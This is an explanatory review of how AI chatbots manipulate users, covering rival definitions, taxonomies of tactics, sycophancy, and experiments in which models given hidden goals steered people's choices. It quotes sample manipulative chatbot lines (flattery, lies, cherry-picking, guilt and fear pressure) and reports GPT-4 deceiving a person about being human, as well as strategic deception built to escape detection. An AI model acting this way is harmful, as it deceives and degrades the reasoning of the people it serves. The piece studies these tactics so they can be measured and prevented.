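# Common mechanisms of manipulation in AI systems and whether safeguards against them transfer across domains

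## What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or degrades a person's reasoning, either by exploiting a bias or by misrepresenting information. Philosophers debated it in connection with advertising and medicine long before chatbots existed. Interest has grown now that people consult chatbots built on large language models about money, illness, politics and their private lives. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) gives three reasons for treating chatbots as a new kind of risk: they can adjust their approach to each reply, they can work in small steps over a long period, and no human reviews the vast majority of their conversations.

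Manipulative conversations can share a mechanism, which may be a training incentive, a representation inside the model, a tactic in the text or a weakness in the listener. The question is whether a safeguard aimed at that mechanism also protects people in domains it wasn't built for. If it doesn't, finance, medicine and politics each need their own safeguards and tests.

### Five kinds of influence in one conversation

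Suppose a bank gives its chat assistant a hidden instruction to move savers into the bank's own investment fund. A customer has $8,000 in a savings account, plans to spend it on a house deposit in two years, and asks whether to leave it there. The assistant answers that the account pays 1% while prices are rising by 3%, so the money buys less each year. It adds that most careful savers like her have already moved their money and that it would be a shame to be the last. When she asks whether the fund can lose money, the assistant falsely says that it never has; the fund fell by 12% the year before. Below the reply is a form with the transfer box already ticked. When she unticks it, the assistant tells her that the bank will freeze her account unless she reconsiders.

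On its own, the remark about inflation is rational persuasion, which means influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence that she can check and weigh. The line about careful savers gives her almost nothing to weigh. Any effect it has comes from her wish to be thought careful and her dislike of being left behind, so it is manipulation even if most savers really have moved. The claim that the fund has never lost money is deception, which means causing false beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

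The ticked box is a nudge because it changes how the options are laid out without removing any of them. The threat to freeze the account is coercion because it leaves her without an acceptable alternative, although her reasoning is intact and she understands exactly what is going on. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind study, makes the same distinctions.

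The line between manipulation and acceptable influence is least clear for nudging. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI site written while the Act was still a draft, defends nudges that make it easier for people to do what is good for them and objects to those that serve the nudger, known as sludge. By that test, the ticked box is sludge. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, uses the term more loosely. It refers to techniques that deceive people "by nudging them into decisions", although a nudge need not deceive anyone, and the ticked box is in plain view.

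### A working definition

El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative AI output in three clauses. The first covers output that a system generates and communicates in a manner likely to convince users to "shape, reinforce, or change their behaviours, beliefs, or preferences". Their definition of rationally persuasive output begins with the same words, so this clause alone doesn't count against a message. It only identifies the output as influence, which includes strengthening an opinion the person already holds.

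Under the definition, manipulative output works "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information". A heuristic is a decision shortcut, such as taking a doctor's word for something, and a cognitive bias is a predictable error that comes from relying on one. Rational persuasion is instead defined as working through relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence.

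The third clause, which has no counterpart in rational persuasion, requires that the output work in ways likely to subvert or degrade the cognitive autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making. This clause is needed because mental shortcuts often serve people well, and prompting someone to use a reliable one does not wrong her.

The definition requires neither secrecy nor intent, and both omissions matter for machines. The word "likely" appears in its first and third clauses, so a message can qualify even if it doesn't sway the user. Akbulut and colleagues build on this framework but put some intention back, describing manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason. It is hard to say what "deliberately" means for a language model.

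Real conversations mix the categories. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. It therefore makes more sense to classify single moves than whole conversations. A recognisable manipulative move, such as flattery or false urgency, is called a tactic.

The definition also separates two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation itself does to a person's reasoning or autonomy, whatever the result. Outcome harm comes from the belief or decision that the influence produced. If the bank's customer gives in to the line about careful savers and the fund then does well, she has suffered process harm but no outcome harm. Outcome harm can also occur without process harm. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, sound arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious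 meal, and that person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does process harm and is therefore wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that this harm always counts against it but other considerations can outweigh it.

Company policies mostly target outcomes, for instance by forbidding content that encourages self-harm, and the test in the EU's AI Act is likewise whether a technique causes or is likely to cause significant harm. El-Sayed and colleagues argue for also considering the process by which a system influences people. Outcomes depend heavily on the person (advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight), while there is wide agreement that manipulation is objectionable in itself. Process is also easier to act on because fewer outside factors affect it. The researchers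 add that process harm probably leads to outcome harm, because people make worse choices when their judgement is degraded. Testing this prediction requires separate measurements of propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, or how far an interaction changes what people believe or do.

### What philosophers disagree about

The most influential account comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Their reasoning is attractive because someone who knows that a salesman is trying to influence them can discount what he says and still make their own decision, which they can't do if the influence is hidden. The account is still in use. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from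 the user, and tests an interface that discloses the manipulation.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, thinks that defining manipulation as hidden influence picks out the wrong cases. An estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies may be manipulating buyers who know exactly what he is doing, and a subscription that is exhausting to cancel wears down customers who see the trick. Much hidden influence is also harmless, because so much ordinary judgement relies on processes outside awareness. Defenders of the definition reply that open pressure is either irresistible, which makes it coercion, or resistible, in which case the person has simply acted on bad reasons. This reply saves the definition, but it implies that a guilt trip in full view manipulates no one. Klenk also has a moral worry that if exposure ends manipulation by definition, the burden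 of exposing it tends to shift to the victim.

The hidden-influence account is also ambiguous about what has to be hidden. If hiding the bank's sales goal throughout the conversation is enough, even the true remark about inflation is manipulative. If the psychological workings of the influence have to be hidden, the remark is fine. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a sensible middle position, treating covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation. The account is attractive when a system's intentions are uncertain, because investigators can find out what the user knew. But it still requires someone to have meant to hide the influence, which in the bank's case is whoever wrote the instruction.

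Robert Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. Akbulut and colleagues borrow his phrase "faulty mental state". The mistake may be a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, like the customer's fear of being left behind. *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises an older version of the theory, which treated manipulation as a kind of trickery, an attempt to get people to violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion.

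That wording requires a manipulator with views about norms, and Klenk objects to this requirement. Suppose a website owner lets software test two page designs and keep whichever sells more, and the winning design happens to contain a trick. Nobody intended to trick anyone, and a language model may have no intentions, or only opaque ones, so the trickery account would not count either case as manipulation. Klenk extends the objection to Noggle's revised theory, which he reads as concerning the *intention* to induce a mistake. If the 2025 formula instead describes only what the influence does, the objection is much weaker, because one could look for mistakes in the listener without examining the system's intentions.

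Klenk proposes that an influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective but its means are not chosen to reveal reasons to the person. He used to call this "carelessness", but *Rethinking Manipulation* drops the term because it suggests laziness, and manipulators often plan with great care. "Indifference" is more accurate. A recommender system that picks videos because they hold attention fits the definition whether or not it wants anything, since "aim" here can mean function. Speech that is indifferent to truth, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, also fits.

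The proposal also suggests a test, comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced had the aim been to give this user reasons. In the bank's case, one could delete the hidden instruction and ask again. The new answer would probably keep the remark about inflation, perhaps add a warning that two years is a short time to hold an investment fund, and probably drop the line about careful savers. Klenk concedes that generative AI might be inherently manipulative by this standard, in which case the standard wouldn't help anyone designing a system.

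Micah Carroll and colleagues, in work of 2023 that El-Sayed and colleagues summarise, take a more piecemeal approach and describe AI manipulation by four criteria:

- Incentive: whether the system's objective rewards changing the person. A recommender system, for instance, may score better if its users become more predictable.
- Intent: whether the system behaves as though it were planning how its conduct affects some objective. This does not require human-like thought, but it excludes effects that come about by chance.
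- Covertness: whether the person is unaware of the influence.
- Harm: whether the person ends up worse off.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* defines manipulation by incentive, intent and covertness, and leaves out harm. The definition is useful because each criterion can be assessed with different evidence: training records for incentive, behaviour across many varied conversations for intent, and interviews with users for covertness.

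El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is the more practical one for measuring AI systems because testers can apply it to a model's output without first establishing the model's intent. However, it joins alternatives with an "or", and Klenk's objection to definitions of that form bears directly on whether safeguards transfer. The fact that two kinds of influence both count as manipulation is no evidence that they work by the same mechanism. A disclaimer, for example, might counter hidden influence but do nothing about open pressure.

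### Four hard cases

A health chatbot tells a man with chest pain and a numb arm that he may be having a heart attack and could die if he waits. The message is true, and it uses fear to get him to act. Calling this manipulation seems absurd, but a definition that covered any bypassing of calm deliberation would include it. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this result by counting relevant emotion as part of good reasoning. Noggle's account avoids it because the fear fits the danger, so there is no mistake. If the chatbot described a one-in-a-million side effect of a vaccine just as vividly, the message would be manipulative on Noggle's account even if every word were true, because the fear would be out of proportion to the risk.

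Among people, flattery is insincere praise, but this definition does not carry over to AI systems. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that these systems have no mental states or emotions, which would mean their compliments can be neither sincere nor insincere. They see some risk of process harm whenever a system builds rapport, because the resulting trust serves manipulation and honest argument equally well. A more workable standard is whether the praise depends on the work's merits. If a system praises an essay but would have given a much weaker one the same compliment, it is showing sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user regardless of merit. Otherwise, the essay earned the praise, and the trust that follows is reasonable.

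Whether a one-sided brief counts as manipulation can depend on the setting, even when the wording is identical. Suppose a debating student asks for the strongest case against rent control and gets one that omits all the contrary evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a persuasive technique, but the student asked for it and knows what she has, so it doesn't endanger her decision-making and the third clause isn't met. If she then posts the text as a neutral summary, her readers haven't asked for a one-sided case or been told that they are reading one. El-Sayed and colleagues' study also covers text that people pass on verbatim like this. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, people set out to learn about a topic by talking to a model that had been instructed to argue for one side.

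The accounts disagree most about the last case, in which a model trained on documents that predate a change in a drug's recommended dose confidently states the old dose. El-Sayed and colleagues' phrase "misrepresenting information", read literally, covers this, as does defining deception simply as causing false beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues require the false belief to be *deliberately* caused, and Carroll's criterion of intent rules out accidents. Klenk's account tends towards including the case, but in doing so it risks counting everything a language model writes as manipulation. I would call a single such mistake an error. If the errors tend to favour a sale or what the user hopes to hear, deception is the better word, even if nothing inside the model marks the statements as false. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues for holding AI-generated content to stricter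 standards on deception and manipulation than people usually apply to one another, which would count against excusing such a pattern for lack of intent.

### Some technical background

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. Preference training then teaches the model which answers are better. In the version Klenk outlines, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people write sample answers for the model to imitate and then rank several of its own answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Automated judges can replace some of the people. The method can penalise only what the judges detect, and Klenk points out that people have a questionable record of noticing manipulation.

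A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company deploying a model places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. The bank's sales goal would go there. Akbulut and colleagues used system prompts to give a model a covert goal. In one condition, they told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the goal without asking for those tactics and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.

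A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, for example messages into manipulative and harmless. Some classifiers use the text itself. Others, called probes, are simple classifiers that detect a property such as lying from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Klenk doubts that text alone is enough to identify manipulation. "You promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, depending on why the speaker says it.

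Most classifiers give each message a score, and researchers often evaluate these classifiers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen manipulative message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With ten messages of each kind there are 100 pairs, and if the manipulative message scores higher in 85 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every manipulative message scores higher than every harmless one.

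A classifier with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are manipulative, and at its chosen cut-off the classifier catches 8 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 990. It then flags 107 messages, 99 of them wrongly.

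## The tactics AI systems use

Many of the manipulative tactics that researchers describe in chatbots are versions of flattery, lying, cherry-picking or pressure. Each exploits a different weakness in the listener, and each has an honest counterpart that can look almost the same in writing. None is specific to one subject, which is the main reason to hope that a safeguard against one would work in several domains.

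### Flattery

Flattery is praise that would be much the same if the person or the work deserved less. It works because people like those who praise them and agree more readily to requests from someone they like. El-Sayed and colleagues take the point about liking from the psychologist Robert Cialdini and apply it to machines. They cite research in which people thought better of an interaction with a computer when it praised them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of belief change in manipulative chatbot conversations, adds that flattery lowers resistance to persuasion. Praising someone's judgement also makes it awkward for them to reject the next suggestion, because rejecting it means giving up the compliment.

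A broker's AI assistant might tell a customer who wants to borrow money to buy shares, "Most people lose their nerve at this point, but you have a real instinct for markets." A health chatbot might tell a man who is tired of his blood-pressure tablets, "You know your body better than any doctor, so trust your feeling about stopping." A campaign's chatbot might tell a voter, "You see through spin better than most people, so this manifesto will make sense to you."

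In all three lines, a compliment replaces the reason. If the broker's customer has noticed that a fund's fees are unusually high, telling her she was right to check them is honest praise and gives her something she can use.

### Lying

A person lies by saying something they know is false. It is hard to establish what a language model knows, so *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets that question aside and counts as deception any output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs.

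El-Sayed and colleagues name no particular bias behind deception, and deception can work without one. A person can reason flawlessly from a false statement and still reach a wrong conclusion. Lies work because people have to rely on what others tell them, since nobody has time to check everything. A lie is more convincing when its source sounds like an expert, and language models can state nonsense with complete confidence.

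A bank's assistant might say of a risky bond, "The government guarantees this up to $100,000," when the guarantee covers only deposits. A health chatbot might say, "Doctors have tested these two drugs together and found no problems," when nobody has run such a test. An election chatbot might say, "Polling stations in your county close at five today," when they close at eight. The honest version is often the same sentence, said when it is true and preferably with a source. An honest system that lacks the information admits it and, in the drug example, sends the patient to a pharmacist.

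A system can also lie about itself. El-Sayed and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 account of GPT-4 posing as a visually impaired human to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

### Cherry-picking

Cherry-picking means presenting true information that supports a conclusion and leaving out information that would weaken it. It works because people tend to judge by what is in front of them without asking what is missing. El-Sayed and colleagues group it with other ways of arranging a choice, including anchors, decoys and framing. An anchor is a first number or suggestion that later judgements stay close to, and a decoy is an extra option that makes one of the others look better. Framing can change a decision even when the data stay the same, as when a doctor describes a treatment by its survival rate instead of its death rate.

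An investment assistant might say, "This fund beat the market in 2019, 2021 and 2023," and leave out the years it did worse. A clinic's chatbot might say, "Nine in ten of our patients are back at work within a month," when the same is true of people who skip the operation. A campaign's chatbot might say, "Crime has risen in four districts under this mayor," although it has fallen in the other sixteen.

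The honest counterpart is a fair summary. It also leaves out nearly everything, but its author chooses facts by how much they matter to the decision, including facts that count against the conclusion.

### Pressure

Pressure makes refusal feel dangerous, shameful or too late, without offering a matching reason to agree. Appeals to fear can exploit people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Appeals to guilt work because people comply more when they expect to feel guilty afterwards, according to research that El-Sayed and colleagues cite. Conformity pressure exploits the need for approval, and false urgency exploits the fear of missing out and leaves less time to think. *The Hidden Puppet Master* lists a harsher form of pressure, the shame spiral, which inflates a small fault into a general failing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* makes the broader point that emotional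 framing can influence people through cues unrelated to an argument's merits.

A lender's assistant might say, "This rate disappears at midnight, and your children will ask why you let it go." A clinic's chatbot might say, "A mother who really cared would have booked the scan by now." A campaign's chatbot might say, "Everyone else on your street has signed, and people will notice that you haven't." El-Sayed and colleagues also include threats, such as a chatbot saying it will end the conversation unless the user complies. Losing a chat rarely leaves someone without an acceptable alternative, so this kind of threat is usually pressure rather than coercion.

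Warnings about deadlines, danger or wrongdoing are honest when they fit the facts. The written definitions that Akbulut and colleagues use to label conversations don't make this distinction consistently. An appeal to fear counts only if it stirs up excessive emotion by exaggerating or inventing a danger. An appeal to guilt counts if it makes someone feel that they have acted wrongly, whether or not they have. False urgency covers any pressure that works by emphasising a limited timeframe, even if the deadline is real. A labeller following these definitions to the letter would pass an urgent but accurate warning about chest pain, but might flag a reminder that tax returns are due tonight.

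The twelve lines above also differ in how much a reader must know about the subject to see what is wrong. Someone who has never bought a share can recognise the compliment to the customer's instinct for markets as flattery, and the remark about a mother who really cared would be a guilt trip in any domain. But a reader must know what the government guarantees to spot the lie about the bond, and how patients do without the operation to spot the clinic's cherry-picking. A safeguard that checks only the wording is therefore more likely to transfer when it targets flattery or open pressure than when it targets lies or selective evidence.

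### Five ways of classifying the tactics

The main taxonomies classify different things, so a tactic that is central to one may be missing from another. El-Sayed and colleagues map the ways in which a system can persuade, together with the features of a model that make each one possible. They drew on published research and on workshops with academics, and arrived at six groups:

- Trust and rapport, which includes politeness, mirroring the user, flattery, sycophancy and claims about a relationship with the user.
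- Anthropomorphism, or seeming human, for example by saying "I", having a human name or simulating emotion.
- Personalisation, which means adapting to what the system remembers or infers about the user's preferences, views, mood or psychological profile.
- Deception and lack of transparency, which includes believable falsehoods, unmarked synthetic content, false identities and fake expertise.
- Manipulative strategies, which include conformity pressure, fearmongering, threats, empty promises, scapegoating, setting "us" against "them", and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own sense of reality).
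- Alteration of the choice environment, which includes anchors, defaults, decoys, framing and cherry-picking.

El-Sayed and colleagues also rank the groups by their risk of process harm. Deception and manipulative strategies rank highest because they directly undermine a person's reasoning. Anthropomorphism, trust and rapport, and altered choice environments are in the middle because they also occur in honest persuasion, and personalisation is last. The researchers say the ordering "is not an exact science" and offer it only as a guide to which safeguards to develop first. One drawback of ranking whole groups is that cherry-picking ranks in the middle, because any conversation involves arranging information somehow, even though a well-chosen set of true statements can mislead as badly as a lie.

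After consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, Akbulut and colleagues chose eight tactics to count in a model's replies. The experts considered these the most important for tracking threats to independent deliberation. The eight are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, conformity pressure, othering and maligning (blaming or disparaging an out-group), creating doubt about the user's own perception, and creating doubt about the user's surroundings, such as the people and news media they rely on.

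The eight tactics do not include flattery or cherry-picking, so a model that won people over with compliments and carefully selected facts would score zero on this measure of propensity. Leaving out cherry-picking is especially convenient for the experiments because the researchers had instructed the model to argue for one side. Their propensity figures mostly reflect the use of pressure, division and doubt.

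Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) based *DarkBench* on dark patterns, the interface designs that steer users against their own intentions. They adapted three patterns from earlier work, added three for language models, and wrote or generated 660 prompts intended to elicit them. Three of the six categories serve the developer fairly directly: brand bias (favouring the company's own products), user retention (fostering a false friendship) and anthropomorphization (presenting the chatbot as a person). The paper defines sycophancy as being even slightly untruthful to reinforce the user's beliefs, and sneaking as changing a text's meaning while claiming only to summarise or rephrase it. The last category, harmful generation, covers dangerous content such as a persuasive essay in favour of starvation diets. It fits the definition of manipulation poorly, because such an essay needn't manipulate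 the person who asked for it.

DarkBench largely leaves out pressure. Kran and colleagues derived its categories mainly from the incentives of a business that sells chatbot subscriptions. They expect other products to show other patterns, such as "confirmshaming", which makes people feel bad about declining an offer.

Shi and colleagues classify only deception, but in more detail. They first classify it by how goal-directed it is. Suppose a model falsely says that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The same sentence could have different causes. The model may have lacked the information and produced a plausible sentence, or it may have had the contrary evidence and agreed with the user because training rewarded agreement. Both are behavioural deception, a side effect of training. The deception is strategic if the model pursues an objective, represents misleading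 the user as a way to advance it, and selects the false statement for that reason.

The taxonomy also classifies deception by its subject, which can be the outside world or the model's own confidence, reasoning, sources or abilities. Strategic deception can also concern the model's promises or goals. Shi and colleagues distinguish three ways of misleading. Fabrication produces false content, omission leaves out relevant truth, and pragmatic distortion uses technically true statements whose framing, emphasis or implications mislead. Quoting a real study out of context, for instance, is a pragmatic distortion about sources.

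*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer and broader list of 15 strategies in three families: those that distort information, those that exploit emotion, and those that conceal a strategy. The comparison below covers the four tactics across all five schemes.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts by | Flattery and sycophancy | Lying | Cherry-picking | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Ways of persuading and the model features behind them | Features of trust and rapport; medium risk | A group of its own; high risk | Part of altering the choice environment; medium risk | Part of manipulative strategies; high risk |
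| Akbulut and colleagues | Countable threats to deliberation | Absent | Mainly false promises and invented dangers | Absent | Guilt, fear, conformity and urgency |
| Kran and colleagues | Design patterns in chatbots | Sycophancy is a category; ingratiation falls under user retention | Spread over several categories | No category of its own | Largely absent |
| Shi and colleagues | Goal-directedness, object and way of misleading | Sycophancy is mostly a side effect of training | Fabrication | Omission and pragmatic distortion | Outside the scheme unless it misleads |
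| Yue and colleagues | Route of influence | Two emotional strategies | Fabrication and fake authority | Part of distorting or concealing information | False urgency and emotional blackmail |

### Is sycophancy a tactic?

Yue and colleagues count sycophancy among their manipulation strategies, which suggests that a model flatters or agrees to get something. They define manipulation as influence towards the manipulator's predefined goals, and their judges check both the model's written reasoning and its replies for hidden intentions. Shi and colleagues consider most current sycophancy a side effect of training, but allow that a sufficiently aware model might agree with people strategically. El-Sayed and colleagues list sycophancy as a feature of the model.

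These positions conflict less than they seem to because they describe different levels. Flattery is a tactic in the text, while sycophancy is the model's tendency to flatter and to agree without good reason, a tendency that may come from training. A single reply can show flattery but not sycophancy. To detect sycophancy, a tester could ask the same question several times while stating opposite opinions, and see whether the answer follows the opinion. Showing that the model is being strategic requires further evidence, such as a change in its behavior when deception no longer benefits it. Shi and colleagues think the difference matters for safeguards, because better training signals should reduce behavior that is a side effect of training, whereas strategic deception calls for limits on the model's objectives.

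Researchers also disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or implicitly. Giving up a correct answer when the user objects is open deference to a position. Selecting evidence that favours the user's opinion, without endorsing it, is implicit deference to a position, so some cherry-picking counts as sycophancy under this scheme. Softening criticism to spare someone's feelings is implicit deference to a person.

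When Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts broadly agreed that deference to a user's position is sycophantic, whether open or implicit. But they reliably recognised deference to the person as sycophantic only in open forms, such as flattery and unwarranted praise.

This disagreement affects measurements. Ye and colleagues report that SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual challenges, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT, which looks at excessive validation in personal advice, ranked it the least sycophantic. Kran and colleagues also found that human labellers and three automated judges agreed less on sycophancy than on harmful generation. Agreement ranged from 0.27 to 0.73 for sycophancy and was at least 0.90 for harmful generation, on a scale where 0 is the level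 expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Ye and colleagues also question Shi and colleagues' decision to treat sycophancy as a kind of deception, because most studies of sycophancy don't measure whether users end up with false beliefs. This doubt is reasonable for gushing compliments that nobody takes seriously, but weaker when a model abandons a correct medical answer because the patient objected, since the reply itself then contains a false statement.

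### Is personalisation manipulative?

El-Sayed and colleagues put personalisation at the bottom of their ranking because fitting an argument to a person can be part of giving good reasons. For example, someone with a history of burnout has special reason to hear about the value of rest. They worry that personalisation makes other tactics work better, such as when a system aims fearmongering at a person prone to anxiety. Akbulut and colleagues do not include personalisation among their eight tactics.

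The low risk ranking is convincing for some kinds of personalisation but not others. Under "adaptation to views", El-Sayed and colleagues describe an assistant that learns that a user doubts human-caused climate change and then shows them less information that contradicts this view. Kran and colleagues illustrate sycophancy with nearly the same case, a chatbot that reinforces climate scepticism after a user mentions reading sceptical articles. Under Ye and colleagues' scheme, the selective version would count as implicit deference to the user's position. The same conduct therefore falls into the lowest-risk group of one taxonomy and counts as a dark pattern in another.

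Whether personalisation is manipulative depends on what the system adapts. If it changes which true and relevant considerations come first, or explains them in words the user understands, the user can still weigh them. If it selects evidence to suit the user's opinion, it is cherry-picking, and if it chooses an emotional appeal to suit the user's anxieties, it is applying pressure. A safeguard against all personalisation would also remove useful explanations, so a better safeguard would target how the system uses what it knows about the user.

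### A true answer that misleads

A labeller can check for a lie by comparing a sentence with the facts. Omission and selective truth are harder to detect because the labeller must consider together what the reply includes, what it leaves out and what the listener already knows.

Suppose 20,000 people take part in a five-year trial of a new drug to prevent strokes. Half take the drug and half take a placebo. There are 40 strokes in the placebo group and 20 in the drug group, while 50 people on the placebo and 150 on the drug have serious bleeding. A patient like those in the trial asks a chatbot whether the drug is worth taking. It replies, "In a five-year trial of 20,000 people, this drug halved the risk of stroke. A stroke can leave you unable to speak or walk. More than 98% of the people who took the drug had no serious bleeding."

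All three sentences are true. Strokes fell from 40 to 20, and 9,850 of the 10,000 people on the drug, or 98.5%, had no serious bleeding. But for every 10,000 people who took it, the drug prevented 20 strokes and caused 100 serious bleeds, so it was five times as likely to cause a serious bleed as to prevent a stroke. The patient will probably conclude instead that the drug is much more likely to help her than to harm her.

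The reply uses both methods that Shi and colleagues distinguish from fabrication. It omits how rare strokes were without the drug and how much rarer bleeding was. It also distorts the comparison by presenting the benefit as a relative change ("halved") and the danger as the share of people who avoided it. Its second sentence emphasizes how bad a stroke is, but the reply never describes a serious bleed.

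A labeller who checked each sentence separately would pass all three. To catch the problem, the labeller has to know the results the reply omits, decide which of them an honest answer would have included, and predict what this patient will infer. Reasonable labellers can disagree about the last two. The reply also omits the drug's price and the countries where the trial took place, which may be harmless. The same three sentences wouldn't mislead a cardiologist who already knew the trial results.

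Shi and colleagues give a similar explanation for a gap in existing tests. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed test fabrication, but only nine test omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, but none focuses on it. They warn that a strategically deceptive system might prefer true but misleading statements because these are the hardest to detect and penalise. In Yue and colleagues' 13,000 simulated conversations, an automated judge found obfuscation but no flat denial of facts. This is consistent with the warning, but it doesn't show that any model chose obfuscation to avoid detection.

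Shi and colleagues propose pairing every factual test with two others, one that checks whether the model reports all the relevant facts and one that checks whether it frames them fairly. Someone would still have to specify the relevant facts, which depend on the domain. For the stroke drug, they include the number of strokes and bleeds in both groups. For an investment fund, they would include its fees and bad years. For a disputed tax policy, people on opposite sides may not agree on which facts are relevant.

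## What manipulation does to a person's autonomy

Autonomy is the ability to run one's life by one's own judgement. Manipulation can separately harm at least four parts of it: having accurate information, being able to weigh that information, holding values that are one's own, and staying able to decide without the AI system.

Suppose a woman has inherited her father's house and asks an estate agency's chatbot whether to sell. If it tells her that local prices are falling when they are rising, she reasons soundly from false information. If it gives her the true prices but hurries her with a midnight deadline that the agency made up, she has too little time to compare the facts. She may have wanted to keep the house in the family at first. If weeks of praise for being "unsentimental" make her ashamed of that wish, the chatbot has changed the standard by which she judges the sale. If she now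 asks it about every decision, she may no longer trust views she forms alone.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are untrue to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. It treats reliance on an AI system as making these harms more likely, but not as a harm in itself. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars, for example, has lost a skill without losing any control over her life. The study makes an exception for skills that a person needs to see the world accurately or act on her values. That exception is a large one for chatbots that give advice, because a person who can't assess a decision without the chatbot also can't tell when its advice is bad.

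Lying damages a person's information but can leave the other parts of autonomy intact. Cherry-picking damages both the information and how the person weighs it, while pressure mostly interferes with the weighing. Flattery is harder to classify. In 2025 experiments that Ye and colleagues summarise, Steve Rathje and colleagues separated validating language from one-sided facts. Validation mainly raised people's enjoyment and their opinion of the chatbot, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. So flattery may do much of its damage indirectly, by getting people to trust and return to a system that also presents facts selectively.

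### Information and the weighing of it

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that breeds dependence or responding to a conflict by blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. One group's assistant had instructions to serve the user, a second group's had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, and a third group's had a hidden incentive and a set of established psychological strategies.

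In financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the covertly manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, so the gap is either 33 or 27 percentage points. In emotional decisions, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. Giving the manipulative assistant psychological strategies made almost no difference (59.6% in financial decisions and 41.5% in emotional ones), so a hidden goal was enough to produce the effect.

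These are large changes in what people said they would choose, though nobody stood to lose money. People also switched to a harmful option in more than a quarter of the financial cases with the neutral assistant, so a bad choice after a conversation is weak evidence that manipulation caused it.

The experiment didn't test whether people switched because they believed something false or because they gave true facts too little weight. Outright lying probably played a small part, since the assistant with the extra strategies fabricated information in 3.9% of its replies about money and 1.9% of those about emotional problems. In the emotional conversations, its most common strategy was "pleasure induction", which tends to evoke pleasant feelings and appeared in 45.8% of replies. Guilt trips appeared in 5.1%.

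Most participants seem not to have noticed the manipulation. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of those with the manipulative assistant found it helpful, as did 78.9% of those whose assistant also had the strategies, compared with 97.5% of those with the neutral one. Only 13.2% of the first group and 28.9% of the second mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, and in the emotional scenarios only 8.1% and 9.7% did. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about motives directly, so more participants may have been suspicious without saying so.

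An AI can give sycophantic advice without having a hidden goal. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven models and found that they affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from an internet forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Some read an AI reply that took the poster's side, and the others read one that agreed with the forum. On a seven-point scale, those who read the sycophantic reply rated their conduct about two points more right than the others did and were about one and a half points less willing to apologise or make amends.

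In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The differences were smaller but in the same direction, at 1.04 points for being in the right and 0.49 for making amends.

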